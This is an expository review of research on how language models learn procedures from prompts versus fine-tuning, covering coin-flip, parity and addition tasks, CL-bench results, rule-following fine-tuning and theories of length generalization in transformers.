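GPT-4 Turbo did almost as well on coin problems without worked examples as with them, so the examples can't have taught it much. The same may be true of LaMDA in 2022. Perhaps it had already learned everything the task needs in pretraining, and the four examples only showed it which task to do. In that case, the prompt called up an existing skill, while fine-tuning had to teach one from short problems, so the prompt's better results wouldn't mean that it taught the coin procedure better.

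### Wrong labels that did little harm

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested what models take from the examples in ordinary classification and multiple-choice tasks. A typical prompt showed 16 texts, each followed by a label such as "positive" or "negative", then a new text to label. In one version, the researchers replaced every label with one drawn at random. A model that relied on the pairs of texts and labels to learn the task should then have done no better than guessing.

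The change made little difference. The researchers tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets, though they tested the two largest on only six. They used two ways of scoring the possible answers for each model. In nearly every case the score fell by at most 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Models did about as well with unlabeled examples as with no examples. They apparently used the prompt to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the format.

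Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels that the examples show, but that they did if learning includes adapting to a format and a set of possible answers. Under the stricter definition, in-context learning may fail on any task whose answers the model can't already work out.

The result doesn't transfer easily to coin flips or addition. Min and colleagues warned that models may rely more on correct examples in artificial tasks, and one model lost nearly 14 points on financial news, even though that was one of their own datasets. Codex's accuracy on addition collapsed when every worked step contained an error, which suggests that a model following a written procedure uses much more of what the examples show.

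### Recognizing a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two possibilities names. Task recognition means working out from the examples which familiar task this is, then applying what pretraining taught. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from inputs to outputs. A model that only recognizes tasks needs to see the inputs and the labels but not which label goes with which input:

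p(y | x, pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = p(y | x, inputs x₁, …, xₖ, labels y₁, …, yₖ)

Here x is the new input, y is its label, and k is the number of examples. Shuffling the labels among the examples would not change such a model's answer.

To separate the two abilities, Pan and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt:

| Version | Labels in the examples | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
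| Gold | Correct words | Recognition and learning |
| Random | Words drawn at random | Recognition only |
| Abstract | A number for each class, with no description of the task | Mainly learning |

In the abstract version, they made a new assignment of numbers for each prompt, because models tend to associate even "0" with "negative". They used 16 classification datasets and three model families (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT) with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

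Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as the number of examples rose from 8 to 32. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points better than guessing. With abstract labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct words. Min and colleagues' result may therefore apply less to larger models, since most of their experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the harm from random labels grows with model size.

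However, the large models only had to learn that 1 stood for "positive" in this prompt, since they could already tell a positive review from a negative one. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with abstract labels rose more slowly. Pan and colleagues accept that their models may have been matching the examples to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition.

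Later research complicates this division. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both abilities during pretraining and found that they compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the models were at in-context learning. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that models represent a task differently when they solve it alone than when it is part of a longer text, which fits poorly with the idea that a prompt simply switches on one stored task. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) breaks a task's definition into components and examines which of them a model recovers from the examples. This approach suits coin flips better because some parts of the task are much more familiar than others.

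### A prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that, for each token a model processes, removing the examples from the prompt and changing certain weights in a particular way gives exactly the same output as keeping the examples. This can sound as if reading a prompt amounts to a small fine-tuning run, which would make the contrast between the two methods much less interesting.

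In a transformer layer, attention gathers information from the text and passes a list of numbers to a small network, which begins by multiplying the list by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the list that attention produces without the examples, and a′ the list it produces with them. The task is to find a change ΔW for which (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. The smallest one is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a cancels the denominator and leaves W(a′ − a), which is exactly what was missing.

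Suppose W leaves its input unchanged, a is (1, 0) and a′ is (1, 2). Then ΔW has a single nonzero entry, a 2, which adds twice the first number to the second. The altered matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), as required, and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. ΔW is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to a stack of layers, where each layer also needs a change to a list of constants.

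The formula gives an equivalent change of weights for any prompt, even gibberish, and for any starting weights, even those of an untrained network. The existence of such a change therefore can't show that a model has learned anything, or whether the examples added an ability or activated an old one.

The change also depends on the token the model is processing. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for every input, whereas a 20-step coin solution written from a prompt corresponds to a different set for each token. Dherin and colleagues did find a single change that approximates a prompt's effect by fitting it to as many as 100 sample questions. It worked on new questions, but only in a one-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers.

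The formula also doesn't predict what fine-tuning would do with the same examples. The successive weight changes can be written as steps of gradient descent, the method behind fine-tuning, but Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of changes can be written this way. Their evidence for a closer resemblance comes from small transformers on the same straight-line problems. Fine-tuning these models on the examples reduced errors at a similar rate to having them read the examples, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions.

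With LaMDA, prompting and fine-tuning led to different behaviour on long coin problems. The equivalence implies that for every token the prompted model got right, some change of weights would have produced the same token without the prompt. But fine-tuning has to find one set of weights that works for all those tokens, and training on short problems doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Rules that the models had never seen

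Film reviews are too familiar to show whether a model can learn a procedure from its prompt. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, contains 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents or collections of material that models were unlikely to know. Experts invented some of the content, such as the laws of a fictional country or a new programming language, created some by altering real facts and definitions, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. Without the material, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

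One task uses the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. The user wants hazardous goods delivered urgently and asks for a command that skips the safety checks. The manual contains no such command. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but its alternative plan left out the compulsory airspace request and didn't fill in the drone or the destination. It met two of the four criteria and so failed the task.

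These are the percentages of tasks that some of the ten models solved, overall and in the three categories closest to learning a procedure or rule:

| Model | All tasks | Applying new rules | Carrying out new procedures | Finding laws in data and running simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 11.7% |
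| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |

The low scores partly reflect strict marking. A model has to meet every criterion in a task, and tasks have 16.6 on average. If it had a 92% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. But Dou and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 ignored relevant parts of the material in 55.3% of its failed answers and misapplied something in 61.5%. Many answers had both faults. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

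Scores also depend on the grader. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1, whose judgements agreed with human checks more than 90% of the time. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the grader, whose own answers passed only 3.7% of the tasks. The paper suggests strict grading and formatting errors as the reasons. Scores from different graders therefore can't show whether newer models have improved.

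Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion benchmark of 405 tasks based on everyday messages, scattered notes and records of activity. According to BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, twelve models averaged 14.5%, and GPT-5.5 did best with 22.2%. These tasks depend more on making sense of messy records than on following an unfamiliar procedure.

CL-bench shows that models can use information that is in the prompt but was not in their pretraining data. Some of the improvement from including the material is trivial, because nobody can apply a fictional statute without reading it. But recognizing that a question is about law does not reveal what the statute requires, so recognition alone can't explain how models solved the tasks they got right.

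CL-bench is a less direct test of learning from worked examples. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of about 17,500 requirements for CL-bench answers to the task or its material. Explicit statements accounted for 71.6% and examples for only 2.0%. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether models can apply written rules, whereas LaMDA had to continue a procedure shown only through examples.

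Dou and colleagues also distinguish the new knowledge in their tasks from the reasoning needed to apply it, which the model already has. A model can judge a case under invented laws by reasoning as it would about real laws.

### The familiar parts of a coin problem

The same distinction applies to the coin:

| Part of the task | Where the ability probably comes from |
|---|---|
| Knowing that a flip turns heads into tails and back | Pretraining, with reminders in the examples |
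| Continuing a numbered list and copying names into it | Pretraining |
| Writing down the coin's state after every person | The examples select this method, though the model may already know it |
| Continuing for 20 people | Probably the ability to continue long lists, since the examples stop after about four people |

Only the combination of procedure, wording and number of people is plausibly new. LaMDA may never have read a 20-step coin solution, but it had certainly read lists with more than four items. So when the prompted model is said to have seen only short problems, this refers to the examples in its prompt. Its ability to continue them came from pretraining on text of many lengths.

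The fine-tuned models started with this ability too, but pretraining gave them little advantage on bit strings and programs. This suggests that fine-tuning made little use of the ability and built a separate solution. Few-shot fine-tuning worked on the ordinary coin problems, but it stopped extending to longer ones when Anil and colleagues used an unfamiliar prompt style. Both results fit the view that prompting works better because it reuses abilities the model has already learned.

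LaMDA could only guess at coin-flip problems when the examples in its prompt left out the steps, so the steps clearly mattered. The model may have learned the procedure from them, or they may only have prompted it to write out a procedure it already knew. Problems about an ordinary coin can't show which happened, because the prompt and pretraining give the same rule.

### A test for a new skill

Reversing the rule in the examples would put them in conflict with what the model learned in training. Every example could show the coin turning over when a person doesn't flip it and staying put when a person does. A model that only recognizes the task would keep writing the usual states, while one that learns from the examples would follow the reversed rule. The test questions need an odd number of people. With an even number, the number who flip and the number who don't are either both odd or both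 even, so the two rules give the same final answer, and a model could get it right without using the examples.

Following the reversed rule would still be a small achievement, because the model only has to swap two familiar actions. A stronger test would use an invented object with five states and three actions, all given meaningless names. A table of 15 entries would specify which state follows each combination of state and action, and the researchers would draw a new table at random for every prompt. There are 5¹⁵ possible tables, about 30 billion, so the model could not have learned the right one in pretraining. Ten examples of four steps could show every entry at least twice, and the test problems could run to 20 or 100 steps.

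Three comparisons would help explain the result. Without any examples, accuracy should be about 20%, because the model can only guess among five states. Accuracy should also fall to about 20% if the researchers choose the outcome of each step in the examples independently at random, because there is then no table to learn. If a model fails with examples but succeeds when the prompt lists the table's 15 entries, it can evidently apply the table but has trouble working it out from examples.

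Success on long problems would show that the model had learned the table from its prompt, but it would already have known how to go through a list and apply a table to each item. The task could make that procedure unfamiliar too by having the current state determine which item comes next, perhaps two places forward or one place back. The model could then no longer solve a long problem by going through the list in order.

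The researchers could fine-tune a second copy of the model on unlimited short problems that use one of these tables, then test it on the same long problems. If the fine-tuned copy failed where the prompted copy succeeded, already knowing the procedure could not explain the difference.

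## Fine-tuning with the rules written into the input

The scratchpads that LaMDA trained on gave the result of each step but never stated the rule behind it. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained models on solutions that quote the rule before each step. After training on only 100 additions of one- to five-digit numbers, GPT-3.5 added 12-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy. The researchers had first found that models trained on examples that don't state the rule learn much less than a general method of addition.

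### A hole in the addition table

There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. Hu and colleagues removed the 441 sums in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on the other 9,559, giving only the answers. Every number from 40 to 60 still appeared in training, but always paired with a number outside that range. They then tested the model on the sums they had removed.

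GPT-2 did well near the edges of the missing square and failed further in. Yet when the researchers trained it on a random 70% of the table, it got all the other sums right. The random version had fewer training examples, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. The two versions differ in how close the missing sums are to the ones in training. A model trained on a random selection and tested on 50 + 50 has very probably seen 50 + 51 or 49 + 50, but with the square removed, the nearest example is 11 places away.

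Hu and colleagues call this case-based reasoning, meaning that a model's accuracy on a problem depends on having trained on similar ones. In rule-based reasoning, removing similar problems from training would make little difference. The failure disappeared when they removed a square only half as wide, but persisted when they used numbers up to 499, which gave 25 times as many sums, and enlarged the missing square in proportion. They found similar failures in four other tasks, including working out how many rabbits and chickens are on a farm from the number of heads and legs.

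None of the missing sums is longer than those in training. The models had learned a shortcut that fails even at lengths they were trained on if the test problems differ enough from the examples.

### Two triangles

With a scratchpad that adds the numbers column by column, GPT-2 got many more of the missing sums right. The remaining errors formed two triangles inside the square. The smaller one contained sums like 47 + 48, where the tens column requires 4 + 4 + 1. This step appears nowhere in the training set, because the ones column never receives a carry and any two numbers in the forties are inside the missing square. The model could still solve 42 + 43, because it had learned that 4 + 4 = 8 from the ones columns of many other sums. The larger triangle contained sums like 57 + 58, where the tens column also produces a carry.

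Hu and colleagues concluded that a scratchpad doesn't produce rule-based reasoning either, because the model only repeats steps it has seen. But their definition allows a rule-based reasoner to memorize basic facts if they are few enough for a training set to cover. Column addition has only 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, and the missing square removed some of them. The model seems to have learned a procedure with gaps in its table of column sums. It had even transferred 4 + 4 = 8 from one column to another, but it hadn't learned to work out a missing entry from the others. An explicit rule for the carry could, in principle, fill such gaps.

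### The hole nearly closes in larger models

The evidence is weaker for larger models that start with useful knowledge. For these, Hu and colleagues mostly used addition in base 9, in which the digits stop at 8 and 1 + 8 is written 10. Meta's Llama-2-7B, trained from random weights, got 30.2% of the missing sums right, compared with 92% with a random split. When they fine-tuned the pretrained version, there was no obvious hole. The hole returned when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, which doesn't change the arithmetic. Fine-tuning apparently drew on what the model already knew about numbers, but only when the model could recognize them. Few-shot fine-tuning had similarly failed on coin problems in an unfamiliar style.

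GPT-3.5 did even better. The researchers removed a square containing 18.5% of a much larger base-9 table, and the fine-tuned model got 97.5% of the missing sums right, compared with 99.98% after a random split. They take this small gap as a sign of case-based reasoning and suggest that stronger models can use more distant examples. That explanation makes the theory hard to test, because any drop in accuracy on the removed sums, large or small, counts as evidence for it, and even the absence of a drop in Llama-2-7B might only mean that the researchers had removed the wrong examples.

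Small transformers can also generalize beyond cases similar to their training examples. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes an experiment on chains of whole-number operations, with one pair of operators missing from the training data. The model worked out the missing combination and beat every method that predicts from similar examples. In a related experiment on a form of parity, success depended partly on how much evidence for the rule was visible in the data. Training on plain examples therefore often leads transformers to rely on similar cases, but they can avoid it.

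### Quoting each rule before using it

Hu and colleagues call their remedy rule-following fine-tuning. The input contains a program for adding two numbers as well as the question. In the training solutions, each line of the program appears just before the step that uses it, followed by the new values of the variables. This is the program with shorter names:

```
answer = []
carry = 0
while a or b:
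    x = a.pop() if a else 0
    y = b.pop() if b else 0
    s = x + y + carry
    answer.insert(0, s % 10)
    carry = s // 10
if carry:
    answer.insert(0, carry)
```

The numbers are lists of digits, so 58 + 7 becomes [5, 8] and [7]. The command `pop` takes the last digit off a list. The loop runs while either list has digits left. The symbol `%` gives the remainder after division, and `//` gives the whole-number part of the result.

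For 58 + 7, the model goes through the loop twice:

| Rule | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a digit left in either number? | [5, 8] and [7], so continue | [5] and [ ], so continue |
| Take the last digit of the first number | 8, leaving [5] | 5, leaving [ ] |
| Take the last digit of the second, or 0 if it is empty | 7, leaving [ ] | 0 |
| Add the digits and the carry | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 | 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 |
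| Put the last digit of the total at the front of the answer | [5] | [6, 5] |
| Calculate the new carry | 1 | 0 |

Both lists are now empty, so the loop ends. No carry remains, and the answer is 65.

The format closely resembles the algorithmic prompt that Zhou and colleagues gave Codex, so this experiment is close to the fine-tuning test they left out.

### Results beyond five digits

All the training additions used numbers with one to five digits. The number of examples varied widely:

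| Model | Training examples | Result on longer additions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 150,000 or 500,000 (the paper gives both figures) | 90–91% at 9 digits |
| Llama-2-70B | 20,000 | 89.8% at 9 digits |
| davinci-002 | 100 | Extends to about 8 digits |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | Over 95% at 12 digits |

Llama-2-7B scored less than 40% on the longer additions after ordinary scratchpad fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5 at 12 digits, Hu and colleagues report accuracy "over 40% higher" with rules than with a scratchpad. That comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because GPT-3.5 did worse with 100 scratchpad examples than with 100 examples that had only the answers. With 5,000 scratchpad examples the model improved a lot but still did worse than with 100 examples that quoted the rules.

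A hundred examples can hardly have taught GPT-3.5 to add. It could already solve 46.2% of 15-digit additions when it answered directly, and its pretraining had included a great deal of Python. Fine-tuning probably taught it to apply this knowledge one line at a time. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn to follow rules in pretraining and that stronger models therefore need fewer examples. The distinction between teaching a model a skill and drawing out one it already has thus applies to fine-tuning as much as to prompting.

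Accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer, though much less sharply than with a scratchpad. In one set of results, Llama-2-7B got 99.6% of six-digit additions right and 90.1% of nine-digit ones. If errors were independent and equally likely in every column, the model got about one column in 1,500 wrong at six digits and one in 87 at nine. It was therefore applying the procedure less reliably to longer numbers.

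In the failed solutions that Hu and colleagues examined, the models always chose the right rule but sometimes applied it incorrectly. A typical mistake was removing two digits from a list instead of one, which is similar to Codex's copying errors.

### Taking the rules out of the input

The program is in the input at test time as well as in training, so the success could be a form of in-context learning. Fine-tuning might have taught the model only to follow a program in its input, in which case the result would provide little evidence about whether weights can store a procedure that works on longer problems.

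Hu and colleagues tested this by removing parts of their format one at a time. One version left the program out of the input, but the solutions still quoted each line before using it. Accuracy did not fall significantly, and in some cases it rose, perhaps because the text was shorter. The model could no longer copy the program from the input, so it must have been producing the lines from its weights.

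Removing the quoted lines from the solutions did much more damage. So did removing the short headings that say what each part of the procedure is for, such as starting the loop. The benefit came from the model writing the rule down just before applying it, whether or not the user had supplied it. This puts the rule close to where the model is writing, and attention can use it directly.

This is fairly strong evidence against the broad form of Anil and colleagues' claim. With the program removed, the input contains no rules or worked examples, and the model was fine-tuned only on short additions, yet it still solves longer ones. Fine-tuning on short problems can therefore produce a procedure that works on longer ones, at least up to roughly twice the training length and in a model that already encodes a good deal of information about addition and programs.

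However, this experiment differs from the 2022 one in several ways. LaMDA had to infer the rule for each step from the results, while these training solutions state it every time. The models, the tasks and the amount of written working also differ. The two results are compatible if learning depends on how much each example reveals, since a model may still learn less from a million short examples that leave the rule unstated than from a hundred that state it.

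### The same rules in a prompt

Hu and colleagues also put the three kinds of solution in prompts, without fine-tuning. They gave GPT-3.5 five worked additions of up to five digits and tested it on numbers with up to ten. On ordinary addition, the model was less accurate with examples that quoted the rules than with examples that gave only the answers. On base-9 addition, which it knew much less well, its accuracy held up well with the quoted rules but was far lower than on ordinary addition with the other two formats.

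The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 had learned shortcuts for ordinary addition in pretraining and that these conflicted with the procedure in the prompt. They conclude that a model needs fine-tuning to follow explicit rules on a familiar task. The coin problem showed the opposite pattern, with prompting doing better on long problems. But the prompting and fine-tuning experiments weren't a controlled comparison, because they used different versions of GPT-3.5 and different numbers of examples. Zhou and colleagues had also gotten good results on ordinary addition with a detailed prompt, which suggests that the conflict depends on the model or on how the prompt presents the procedure.

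Examples in a prompt can encourage case-based reasoning too. For each of 14 base-9 additions, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten worked examples, five of them random and five almost identical to the question. They left out different combinations of examples and measured the effect. The similar examples contributed more in every case. Hu and colleagues infer that models may be unable to extract a rule from worked examples unless they learned it in pretraining.

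That goes further than the experiment supports. The near-copies already contained most of the steps needed for the answer, so they would have been more useful to any sensible method. The researchers had also selected the 14 additions because the full set of examples helped a great deal. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model has learned a general rule just because a few examples in its prompt raised its score.

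### Learning to follow rules in general

A drawback of rule-following fine-tuning is that each new task needs its own rules and training. In *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach rule-following as a general skill. Their method, Meta-RFFT, first trains a model on many tasks with the rules in the input, then adapts it to a new task.

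They collected 88 tasks, 74 of them from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They used 76 for the first stage, including the coin problem, and held back 12, including addition, moving all the zeros in a list to the end, and checking whether a text reads the same in both directions. Each of these tasks has a natural length, such as the number of digits or items.

The researchers first trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on problems of length 1 to 15. In the second stage, they trained each model on 5,000 examples of one new task, with lengths of only 1 to 5, and tested it on lengths up to 30. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original models on the new task alone, using answers, scratchpads or quoted rules.

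The smaller model's accuracy fell fairly slowly with length after Meta-RFFT, and faster with the other methods. The larger model lost very little accuracy even at length 30. In *Beyond Single-Task* (2025), a revised version of the paper with 86 tasks, the larger model got 95% of 30-digit additions right. DeepSeek-R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters, got 72%, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B got 32%. Neither was specially trained on addition.

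On some tasks, models that skipped the first stage and were trained only on quoted rules for that task did worse than models trained on scratchpads or even plain answers. The 2024 success with addition therefore doesn't carry over to every procedure.

Many of the errors came from models stopping the loop too early or repeating steps until they ran out of room. Meta-RFFT greatly reduced these mistakes, so part of what transferred between tasks was the ability to repeat a procedure the right number of times. The improvement was not explained by a better fit to the training examples. When the researchers stopped the second stage early, the Meta-RFFT models fitted the short examples less well than the comparison models but still did better on long problems.

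Length 30 is six times the longest example of the new task but only twice the longest problem in the first stage, so the test is less extreme than it looks. The researchers also used length-31 problems from the first-stage tasks to decide when to stop that stage. The models didn't train on those problems, but the choice still favoured versions that worked at long lengths. Such a choice can matter a lot, because in the LaMDA experiments, models that were equally good on short problems differed widely on long ones.

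Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar transfer without written rules in *Extrapolation by Association*. Training a transformer on longer problems from one task can help it with longer problems in a related task where it has trained only on short ones. Some of Meta-RFFT's success may therefore come from practice with longer loops rather than from a better understanding of rules. However, one small test suggests that the Meta-RFFT models learned more than particular commands. After a first stage with rules in Python, the smaller model still did better than the comparison model on a new task, repeatedly adding up a number's digits, with rules in ordinary English.

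In another experiment, Hu, Kang and colleagues skipped the second stage. In the first, they put a worked example in every input, as in few-shot fine-tuning, and added 100,000 artificial problems, each with a program assembled at random from 22 pieces of code. They then gave the model the rules for a task held back from training, along with one worked example. On the LeetCode tasks, it did much better than the original Qwen model with the same kind of prompt. The model could not have memorized the programs for these tasks in training, as it could with addition in 2024, so it needed the rules in the prompt, but training on other tasks had made it better at following them.

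## Fine-tuning on traces designed to extend

The scratchpad that LaMDA trained on is only one way to write out parity. When Anil and colleagues hid the tokens that each step didn't need, a model trained on short strings learned a step that worked at any length. Fine-tuning may therefore have failed because the format made the right tokens hard to find. If so, a better format should fix it. Several groups have since trained transformers on short problems with redesigned steps, and some of the models stay accurate at twice the training length or more. Most of these models started from random weights, so the experiments mainly show what training can achieve without pretraining.

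### Tasks that suit a transformer

Some tasks extend to longer inputs without any redesign. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers to count from one given number to another. Models trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect up to 150, the longest length tested. Sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying a string without repeated symbols also extended well. For ordinary addition and parity, accuracy was no better than guessing on problems just five tokens longer than those in training.

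Whether a model can copy strings longer than those it was trained on depends on whether the symbols repeat. If every symbol is unique, the model can find the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and copy the one that follows, which works at any length. If the string contains only a's and b's, the last symbol matches many places, so the model has to keep count of its position. Models failed to copy longer strings of this kind.

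To make the idea precise, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can check which of two positions comes first, or move to the next or previous one, but it can't calculate with positions, such as to find the middle of the input. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to extend to longer problems if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on those examples.

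The idealized learner of Chen and colleagues also picked the simplest rule that fit, but it measured simplicity by the number of internal states. Parity needs only two states, so it is one of the easiest tasks by that measure. It is much harder by the RASP-L measure, because a transformer can't go through the bits one at a time before it answers.

Writing down the running parity removes the need for a loop, but the model still has to find the next bit. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues therefore put a label, which they call an index hint, before every bit. For the string 00110, the input and solution are

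```
a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0 > + c - d +
```

The solution starts with a plus sign, for even parity. It then lists the label of each 1 in the string, followed by the new parity, with a minus sign for odd. After writing "c -", the model has to find the next label with a 1 beside it, which is d, and reverse the sign. It can search for labels instead of counting positions, and it skips the 0s.

The researchers trained 20 models at each maximum length and tested them on 50-bit strings. Some of the models trained on up to 30 bits made no mistakes, and neither did any of those trained on up to 40. This is a proportionally smaller increase in length than in the LaMDA experiment, which went from about 20 bits to 40. Labels probably don't fully explain the difference either. The coin problems had numbered lines and names, yet LaMDA did worse on the longest ones after fine-tuning without worked examples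 than with a prompt alone.

The choice of short examples matters too. A carry passes through a column only when the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten in random additions, so long chains of carries are rare. Models trained on random additions with labels, and with the answer written in the usual order, failed when a carry had to travel further than in training. They succeeded after the researchers chose training problems in which short and long chains were equally common, without making the numbers longer. Even with unlimited data up to a fixed length, what a model learns therefore depends on the mix of examples, which can favour a shortcut or rule it out.

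The conjecture has weak points. There is no general way to compute the shortest program that fits a training set, and the conjecture doesn't predict how far a model will extend. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random weights starts out mixing many computations together.

### Copying the last step with a small change

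In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proposed a scratchpad format that could in principle suit any algorithm. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time, may replace it, and moves one place left or right. Each step changes at most one symbol on the tape. Each line of a Turing Program similarly copies the previous line with a few small changes.

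In their format, 5278 + 146 looks like this, with each step on its own line:

```
5278+146
527i+14g(1,4)
52h+1e(1,24)
5c+b(0,424)
f+^(0,5424)
5424
```

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits that the current step adds. The brackets contain the carry and the answer so far. In the second line, i and g are 8 and 6, which make 14, so the model writes 4 and carries 1. To produce the third line, it drops i and g, copies the remaining digits, and turns the last digit of each number into a letter, so 7 becomes h and 4 becomes e. Then it adds 7, 4 and the carried 1 to get 12, puts the 2 in front of the 4, and carries 1 again. The caret in the fifth line shows that the second number has no digits left.

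Hou and colleagues trained transformers with 150 million parameters on problems of up to 50 digits or examples:

| Task | Longest in training | Length tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fitting a straight-line rule by gradient descent | 50 examples | 80 examples | 95%, allowing small rounding errors |

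Besides the format, the method used Hard-ALiBi, a form of attention in which some heads attend only to the last few tokens and the others attend to the whole text without position information. Earlier researchers had found that it helps transformers copy long strings, and a Turing Program consists mostly of copying. Even so, results on long additions varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

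Hou and colleagues also prove that a RASP program can simulate most Turing machines in this way. The program finds its place by looking up the last n tokens it copied, so the proof requires that no sequence of n tokens appears twice. Long numbers with random digits usually meet this condition for a modest n, but bit strings don't. A 40-bit string contains 36 sequences of five bits, but only 32 different ones exist, so at least one must repeat.

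The evidence that the method works for any algorithm is weaker than the title suggests. Hou and colleagues generated ten random Turing machines and trained a model on each. The models were almost perfect on tapes two to three times the training length, but they had to predict only a single step. The researchers acknowledge that errors could build up over a full run and that such long traces may be impractical.

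### A window of fixed size

A correct one-step rule extends to any length if it always receives the right inputs. Xiao and Liu (2024), in *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason*, ask when a learner can tell which inputs those are. They define R as the greatest distance between two elements that belong to the same step, taken over every step of every possible problem:

R = sup |i − j|

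The positions of the two elements are i and j, and "sup" means the smallest bound that covers all cases. If R is finite, a window of 4R + 1 elements is always enough to decide whether the element at its centre belongs in the next step. If a step can also have only finitely many inputs, a finite set of short examples can cover everything the learner needs for problems of any length.

For parity, Xiao and Liu write the running parity underneath the bits, with a question mark at the next place to fill in. Halfway through the string 1011, the model sees

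```
bits     1 0 1 1
parity   1 1 ?
```

The next step uses the bit above the question mark and the parity to its left. Both are 1, so the new parity is 0, and the question mark moves one place to the right:

```
bits     1 0 1 1
parity   1 1 0 ?
```

Now the bit is 1 and the previous parity is 0, so the last parity is 1, which is correct for a string with three ones. Everything a step needs is in two neighbouring columns, so R is 1 for a string of any length. A window of three columns is enough, and its six cells each contain a 0, a 1 or a question mark, which gives at most 3⁶ = 729 windows. A small transformer trained on strings of up to seven bits got every string right in a test on strings of up to 20 bits.

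In LaMDA's format, the distance from the latest parity to the next bit grew with the string, so R had no limit.

Anil and colleagues' padded strings kept this distance fixed, but their model still made many errors. This is consistent with the theory, which requires the training data to include every possible window. If R is 40, a window has 161 elements, and even with only two symbols there are more than 10⁴⁸ ways to fill it, so limiting R is useful in practice only if the limit is small. The theorem also shows only that some rule fits all the windows and extends, not that training will find it.

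Some formats work even though R is unlimited. When addition is written on one line, as in 123 + 567, the two digits to add next get further apart as the numbers grow. Xiao and Liu call a format (n, r)-consistent if n separate windows of r elements can always cover the elements used in the next step, and if the contents of those windows always determine whether the element at the centre of each belongs in that step. One-line addition fails the second requirement. After the ones column of 123 + 567, the next digits to add are 2 and 6, at the centres of "123" and "567". The same two windows appear in 12342 + 45678, but there the next digits are 4 and 7, so the contents of the windows don't determine whether 2 and 6 should be added next.

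Putting a marker under the next digit to process removes the ambiguity about which digit that is. A transformer trained on one-line additions of about seven digits failed on longer ones, while models trained with markers, or with the two numbers stacked as in school arithmetic, made no errors up to about 20 digits. Multiplying two long numbers needed eight rows and nine kinds of marker. With these, a model trained on numbers below a million made no errors on numbers of up to 11 digits.

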